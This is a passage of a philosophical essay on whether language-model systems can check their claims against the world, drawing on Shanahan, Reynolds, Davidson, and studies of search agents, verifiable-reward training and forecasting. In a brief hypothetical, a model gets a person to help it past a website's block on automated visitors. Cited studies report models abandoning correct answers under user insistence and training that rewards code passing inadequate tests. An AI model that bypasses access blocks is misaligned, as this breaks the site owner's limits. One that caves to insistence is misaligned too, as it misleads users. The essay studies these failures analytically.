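With a search engine, BOT could look up sources as Alice does. Most leading chatbots can now use one, and many can also run code, examine photographs and operate other software. In 2022, Shanahan asked whether each of several such additions would let a system check its words against the world.

### From search engines to robots

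Shanahan considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia or another reliable site and edits its model's parameters to keep the predictions accurate. After Burundi moved its capital, such a system would stop giving "Bujumbura" as the answer. Shanahan accepts that this strengthens the case for attributing beliefs to the whole system, but says the network inside is still a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before. He also thinks a person who checks Wikipedia does more than update a model of which words follow which. A person is an animal who shares a world with other speakers, and what people expect of someone with a belief depends on that common nature.

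This last reason concerns how unlike people these systems are, whereas the original argument concerned whether they can find out that they are wrong. A visitor from another planet would share none of our evolutionary history but could still read an encyclopedia and change its mind.

Shanahan imagines a system that accepts images, guesses what a picture shows, verifies the guess, perhaps by consulting a person, and then undergoes further training so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for such a system. But most image systems of the time relied on a fixed model of which words go with which pictures. Shanahan calls the relationship between a picture and such a system's words "mere correlation", while the relationship between the world people share and the words they use about it is causal. If dogs in the training pictures often appear beside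 kennels, the system may produce "This is a picture of a dog" when shown an empty kennel.

The contrast isn't quite right, because a dog in front of a camera does cause the system's output, by way of the pixels. A person glancing at a kennel in the dark can also wrongly conclude that a dog is there. But Alice can call the dog and see whether anything comes out. A fixed system that receives one picture can't find out whether its answer depends on the dog or the kennel. If it could request a second picture taken after the dog had left, it would be much closer to Alice's position, even without a body.

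Shanahan's last step is SayCan, a robot system from 2022. A user might ask the robot to clear up a spill. The language model rates how useful it would be to take each possible action, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether the action is possible. If there is no sponge nearby, the robot does something else. Shanahan considers this much more humanlike, since people settle disagreements by consulting the world, or "triangulating" on it. But SayCan's language model had learned from text alone, never by talking to people while doing something with them, and the robot used language only to take instructions and describe its actions. The language model also didn't learn from the sensor readings, so even after the robot failed to detect a sponge, the model would rate finding one just as highly the next day.

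In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) doubt that an intelligent agent needs a body. They argue that it needs surroundings that respond consistently to what it does, and that these can be digital. They imagine a language model on a server that tries to earn money online by fixing code and selling small programs. The model compares what each method earns and asks a cooperative person for help when a website blocks automated visitors. They are writing about intelligence, not belief, but their example shows a problem with ranking systems by how much they resemble people. The model can check its own earnings as well as anyone could, but it would have to ask the person to check whether a pot is full of water.

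### What could correct a particular claim

Reynolds builds his account around differences of this kind. He asks what could correct a system about a given matter, rather than how humanlike the system is. He returns to the octopus on the telegraph cable and to Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber to separate having content from being open to correction. Reynolds points out that, whether or not their words refer to anything, everything reaches them both through messages, so a mistake that never comes up in the messages can't affect what they send.

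Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces or keeps. That effect can predate the model. If geographers corrected their maps before anyone wrote the training text, the model still benefits from those corrections. But the corrections must have been aimed at the facts. A model trained on propaganda also inherits the effects of many revisions, most of which made the text more persuasive.

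A system has what Reynolds calls "corrective control" only if it can detect and repair a new mistake. This requires five things:

1. The relevant fact can reach the system.
2. The system can register that its output doesn't match.
3. The check doesn't simply reproduce the original error.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The system can improve its output in time.

Suppose a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and raises correct alerts, but the staff ignore every one. The first four conditions hold and the fifth fails. Reynolds counts the staff as part of the system, so the system can't correct itself even though the monitor works.

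He then predicts where different systems should go wrong, depending on what can correct them.

| System | What can correct it | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only, pretrained | Nothing new after training, only corrections that its authors had already made | Recent events, obscure facts, local observations and measurements |
| Tuned on human ratings | Raters' judgements during training | Matters that the raters didn't check |
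| With retrieval | Current records | Matters that need observation or experiment, and records that are out of date |
| With tools | Results of calculations, measurements or running code | Wrong choice of tool, old data and incomplete tests |
| With images | What a current picture shows | Calibrated measurement and the effects of actions |

Retrieval can also give an answer a citation without making the answer more accurate. A search may return half a record, or a passage that is worded like the question but is about something else.

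Reynolds offers predictions and proposed tests, not results from real models. In one proposed test, a medical system answers questions that depend on published guidelines and questions that depend on a particular patient's current condition. Retrieval should help mainly with the first kind and a measuring tool mainly with the second. He also describes simulations, but they use invented data, and he acknowledges that they can't show that his account describes real systems. His account is still useful for organising the evidence because it distinguishes having a source of information from being able to use it.

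### Learning from tests

Checks can operate during a model's training or its use. During training, they often take the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer instead of a human rater. *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as effective for coding and mathematics.

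Suppose a model must write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the function counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small programs that compare its results with known answers.

1. The model writes eight different functions.
2. The training program runs the tests on each one. Two functions pass every test and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.
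3. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The successful functions now have a value of 0.75 and the others −0.25.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the successful functions more likely and those of the others less likely.
5. It repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

For mathematics, a proof checker can replace the tests. It gives a reward of 1 if every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, and 0 otherwise.

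Unlike human ratings, tests fail a function that returns the wrong number even if it looks right to everyone. Hofweber and colleagues argued that fine-tuning with truthful raters can give a model's internal states the function of tracking truth, and this difference strengthens the case. But the tests may cover too little. If a model is asked for a function that finds the median, and every test list has an odd number of items, a function that sorts the list and takes the middle item will pass. Training would reward that function even though it might return 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5.

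Reynolds thinks all five of his conditions can hold during such training if the tests are good enough. Once training ends, they no longer hold for the model on its own. It may write better functions, but if nobody runs the code, nothing will reveal its mistakes. He compares it to a model that learned arithmetic from a checker but still can't tell whether a new answer is right. A person who learned to spell from a strict teacher is in a similar position without a dictionary, though she can go and find one.

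### A search that changes an answer

Suppose engineers let the chatbot built on the 2018 model check its answers with a search engine, and a user asks for the political capital of Burundi.

1. Without help, the model would answer "Bujumbura". It has learned to search first, so it produces a query.
2. The surrounding program runs the query and adds the results to the model's input.
3. An old travel guide gives Bujumbura, while a more recent news report gives Gitega.
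4. The model produces a note that the sources conflict and that the guide is older, then requests a government page, which confirms the move.
5. The chatbot answers "Gitega" and explains that the capital changed in 2019.

The scholar in the windowless library differed from a bare model mainly because she could choose another book to settle a doubt. This system can also choose another source, and new sources are added over time. But the correction may not last, because the model would produce "Bujumbura" again in a new conversation without search. Reynolds notes that stored memory can carry a correction into later conversations if the system loads that memory.

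Any of the steps can fail. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) give the example of an employee who asks a company's search assistant to check a refund rule it got wrong. The assistant might list the right policy without opening it, read the policy and repeat its mistake, or keep searching until it runs out of attempts. Each failure has a different cause, but none leaves the employee better off.

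Pagadala and colleagues separated these causes by recording wrong answers that models gave without sources, then inserting each one into a conversation as the model's earlier answer or the user's belief. In one experiment they supplied passages containing the right answer, so the models didn't need to search. A confident wrong answer presented as the model's own still lowered the accuracy of Nemotron, a fairly small model, by 16.1 percentage points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. When the user's insistence stopped gpt-oss from answering correctly, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

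They also let two models search. Returning 20 results per search instead of five made the models 8.6 percentage points more likely to find a document with the answer, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Putting the right page at the top of the list often didn't help either, because the models didn't open it. Replacing an irrelevant passage in the input with the decisive one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and gave no answer. This part of the study used only about 25 questions per model, but the differences are large.

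These results fit Reynolds's account well, since the fact often reached the system without correcting the answer. Larger models have the same problem. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 often failed when the text it had retrieved stated the answer. Sometimes the model missed the answer in a long text, and sometimes it relied on what it had learned in training instead.

### One false page

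A system that always changed its answer to match the latest page would avoid these failures, but it wouldn't have a criterion of truth. To have one, it must also resist bad evidence, as BOT would have to if Alice wrote that she had driven south from Rwanda into Uganda, which is to the north.

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a direct test with 100 research tasks. In one, an agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery records. Together these lead to Brindle Components, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then added one short trade article that wrongly named Orison Fabrication and changed nothing else.

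| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | False answer on tasks it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Most of these models could work out the answer, since they did so when the article was absent. When it was present, they tended to search less and accept its claims, sometimes after retrieving records that refuted them. Telling the models to verify their answers helped but didn't remove the problem.

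A simple calculation shows how stopping early can do so much damage. Suppose an agent has found the false answer and needs *m* more steps to refute it, and before each step there is a probability *s* that it stops and gives the false answer. It then ends up wrong with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 5, this is about 67 per cent. Letting the agent search for longer makes no difference, because it stops on its own.

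The test is hard, because the false article was the only document that answered the question directly, and a busy person might have trusted it too. Stronger models have come out since. But an auditor who had the delivery records and still copied the trade article would be doing her job badly, and these agents made the same kind of mistake on most of the tasks they could otherwise solve. Their search engine gave them access to evidence, but they did not reliably use it as a criterion of truth.

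### Proofs that a program checks

A machine-checked proof leaves much less to the model's judgement. Someone writes a mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean, and the model writes a proof in the same language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps, regardless of how confidently the model presents it. If a step doesn't follow, the program returns an error at that step, and the model can try again.

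A proof checker removes a difficulty that Shanahan raised in 2022. He trusted theorem provers because the process that produces their sentences follows the rules of logic, and he thought nobody could fully trust a language model's arguments without reverse engineering the model to find a similar mechanism. A proof checker makes this unnecessary because it examines the finished proof, which is valid if it passes, even if the model found it by a lucky guess.

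Proof checking gives a model an external criterion without any contact with the physical world. Reynolds cites it to show that correction doesn't have to depend on perception. But a checker establishes only that the formal statement has been proved. It can confirm that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such numbers. Someone who meant to prove something else would have to notice that this wasn't the statement they intended. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what its users need.

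Much of mathematics still relies on human readers to check proofs. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. About 30 expert referees assessed the proofs without knowing who had written them, and scored correctness separately from exposition and the crediting of sources. Unlike raters who approve an answer because it is pleasant, these referees can find errors by following the argument themselves. But they can miss a faulty step that a proof checker would catch.

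### Forecasts that events decide

Forecasting tests claims against the world. If a chatbot gives a probability that a company will deliver a certain number of cars by March, the answer can't be in its training text, and people's approval of the forecast won't change how many cars the company delivers.

Events can serve as the judge in training too. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide from an AI company, describes a training run with 1,024 questions in which a model makes 32 forecasts for each. The reward depends on the probability *p* that the model gave and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One suitable rule is

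reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores only 0.70. Over many questions, a model therefore scores best by giving accurate probabilities rather than by sounding certain.

A single event is a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), written with the forecasting company Mantic, gives an example in which an overconfident forecast beat an accurate one in 60 per cent of 250 simulated outcomes, although the accurate one scored better on average. The developers therefore based part of the reward on a forecast from several leading models. This makes training steadier, but it reintroduces agreement as a second standard, and any error those models share will affect the reward.

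The developers also avoided waiting for outcomes by using questions about events that had already happened. They gave the agent only news and data from before each question's date. The finished agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. In an earlier project, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Giving every question the same probability, based on how often similar events had happened before, would have scored 22.3.

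*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training a small model on news events also reduced its false statements on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This is a little surprising on Reynolds's account, which predicts that a new check will help mainly with what it covers. Perhaps the model learned something general about when to be unsure, which would help with old facts as well as future events.

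The best systems now forecast about as well as experts. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

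A good score doesn't always show how a forecaster reached its answers. ForecastBench, another comparison, includes questions that come with the current price on a prediction market, which already reflects what many people think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading systems as nearly as good as the best human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) replies that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price it was given, and that 442 had done worse. A system could do respectably on those questions by repeating the price. Events would still decide whether it was right, but the market's traders would have done most of the work of following the evidence.

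An outcome also arrives too late to correct the forecast it is used to check. If a model gives a 90 per cent chance of rain and the next day is sunny, that result can improve only later forecasts, and only if someone trains the model on it or the system records and uses it.

### Whether the check belongs to the model

Shanahan thinks only a whole system can have a criterion of truth, and Reynolds likewise attributes corrective control to the whole system. In one way this is plainly right, because the 2018 model gives the wrong capital without the search engine. But Alice couldn't check the capital of Burundi without an atlas, a phone or a trip there either. When she looks it up in an atlas, people credit her with finding out, rather than her and the atlas together.

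In the example about Gitega, the model's output determined what to search for, which source to prefer and when to stop, while the surrounding program only fetched pages. This counts against the objection that Alice uses her atlas, whereas engineers merely connect a model to a search engine. The results in *DRNOISE* suggest that both the model and the surrounding program matter. With identical search tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash adopted the false answer much less often than DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the difference was partly due to the models. GPT-5.4 lost 66 percentage points of accuracy with those tools but 48 in a different research system, so the surrounding program also affected the results.

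Without instruments, Alice can do more than a bare model can. She can look, touch, ask and remember, and she usually retains what she learns. A bare model has only its input, and what it learns during a conversation is lost unless something stores it. But it may be fairer to compare the bare model with Alice's brain than with Alice. A brain without eyes, ears or hands couldn't check anything either, and nobody takes this to show that Alice has no criterion of truth.

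The comparison doesn't show that the whole system has beliefs. Reynolds says that a system with corrective control needn't be a thinking subject. If the staff responded to the monitor's alerts, the thermometer, monitor and staff together would meet all five of his conditions, but we wouldn't credit the group with a belief about the temperature beyond the staff's own beliefs. A whole system with good tools can therefore overcome Shanahan's objection that it has no external criterion and still lack beliefs for some other reason.

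### A pot in front of a camera

Davidson's requirements are stricter, because he asked for another speaker and a shared object as well as a way to find errors. Suppose Alice points her phone's camera at a pot and asks a chatbot whether it is full. The chatbot says it is. Alice says the camera is only showing a reflection on the lid, and takes the lid off. The chatbot then says the pot is empty.

If Alice had only typed a description of the pot, she alone would have seen it. Reynolds makes this point against Jessica Pepp's suggestion that models come into contact with objects through what users write about them. Nothing in the exchange would reveal that Alice was wrong. With the camera, Alice and the model can both see the pot, as in triangulation, and each can respond to it and to what the other says about it.

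A computer program can be a shared object too. If Alice and the chatbot disagree about whether her program works, either of them can run it, and neither can change the result by insisting. Verheggen thought a speaker gets the idea of objective truth from disagreements settled this way. Many conversations between programmers and chatbots now seem to have this structure.

However, the chatbot must be able to keep its answer when someone disagrees, which Nemotron often failed to do. If a chatbot agrees that the pot is full whenever Alice says so, its agreement is not a second opinion, even though it has its own view of the pot. It would have to change its answer when she lifts the lid but not when she merely repeats herself.

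Davidson would also ask about the chatbot's past, as he did with the computer that produces "That's a dog" on cue. A model trained on photographs has had contact with pictures that people took of pots, but it has never filled a pot or knocked one over. But during reinforcement learning, a model writes code, the code runs or fails, and the result changes the model. This gives it the history of learning from causal interactions that Davidson said an artefact would need, although that history gives the model a better claim to mean something by "loop" than by "pot".
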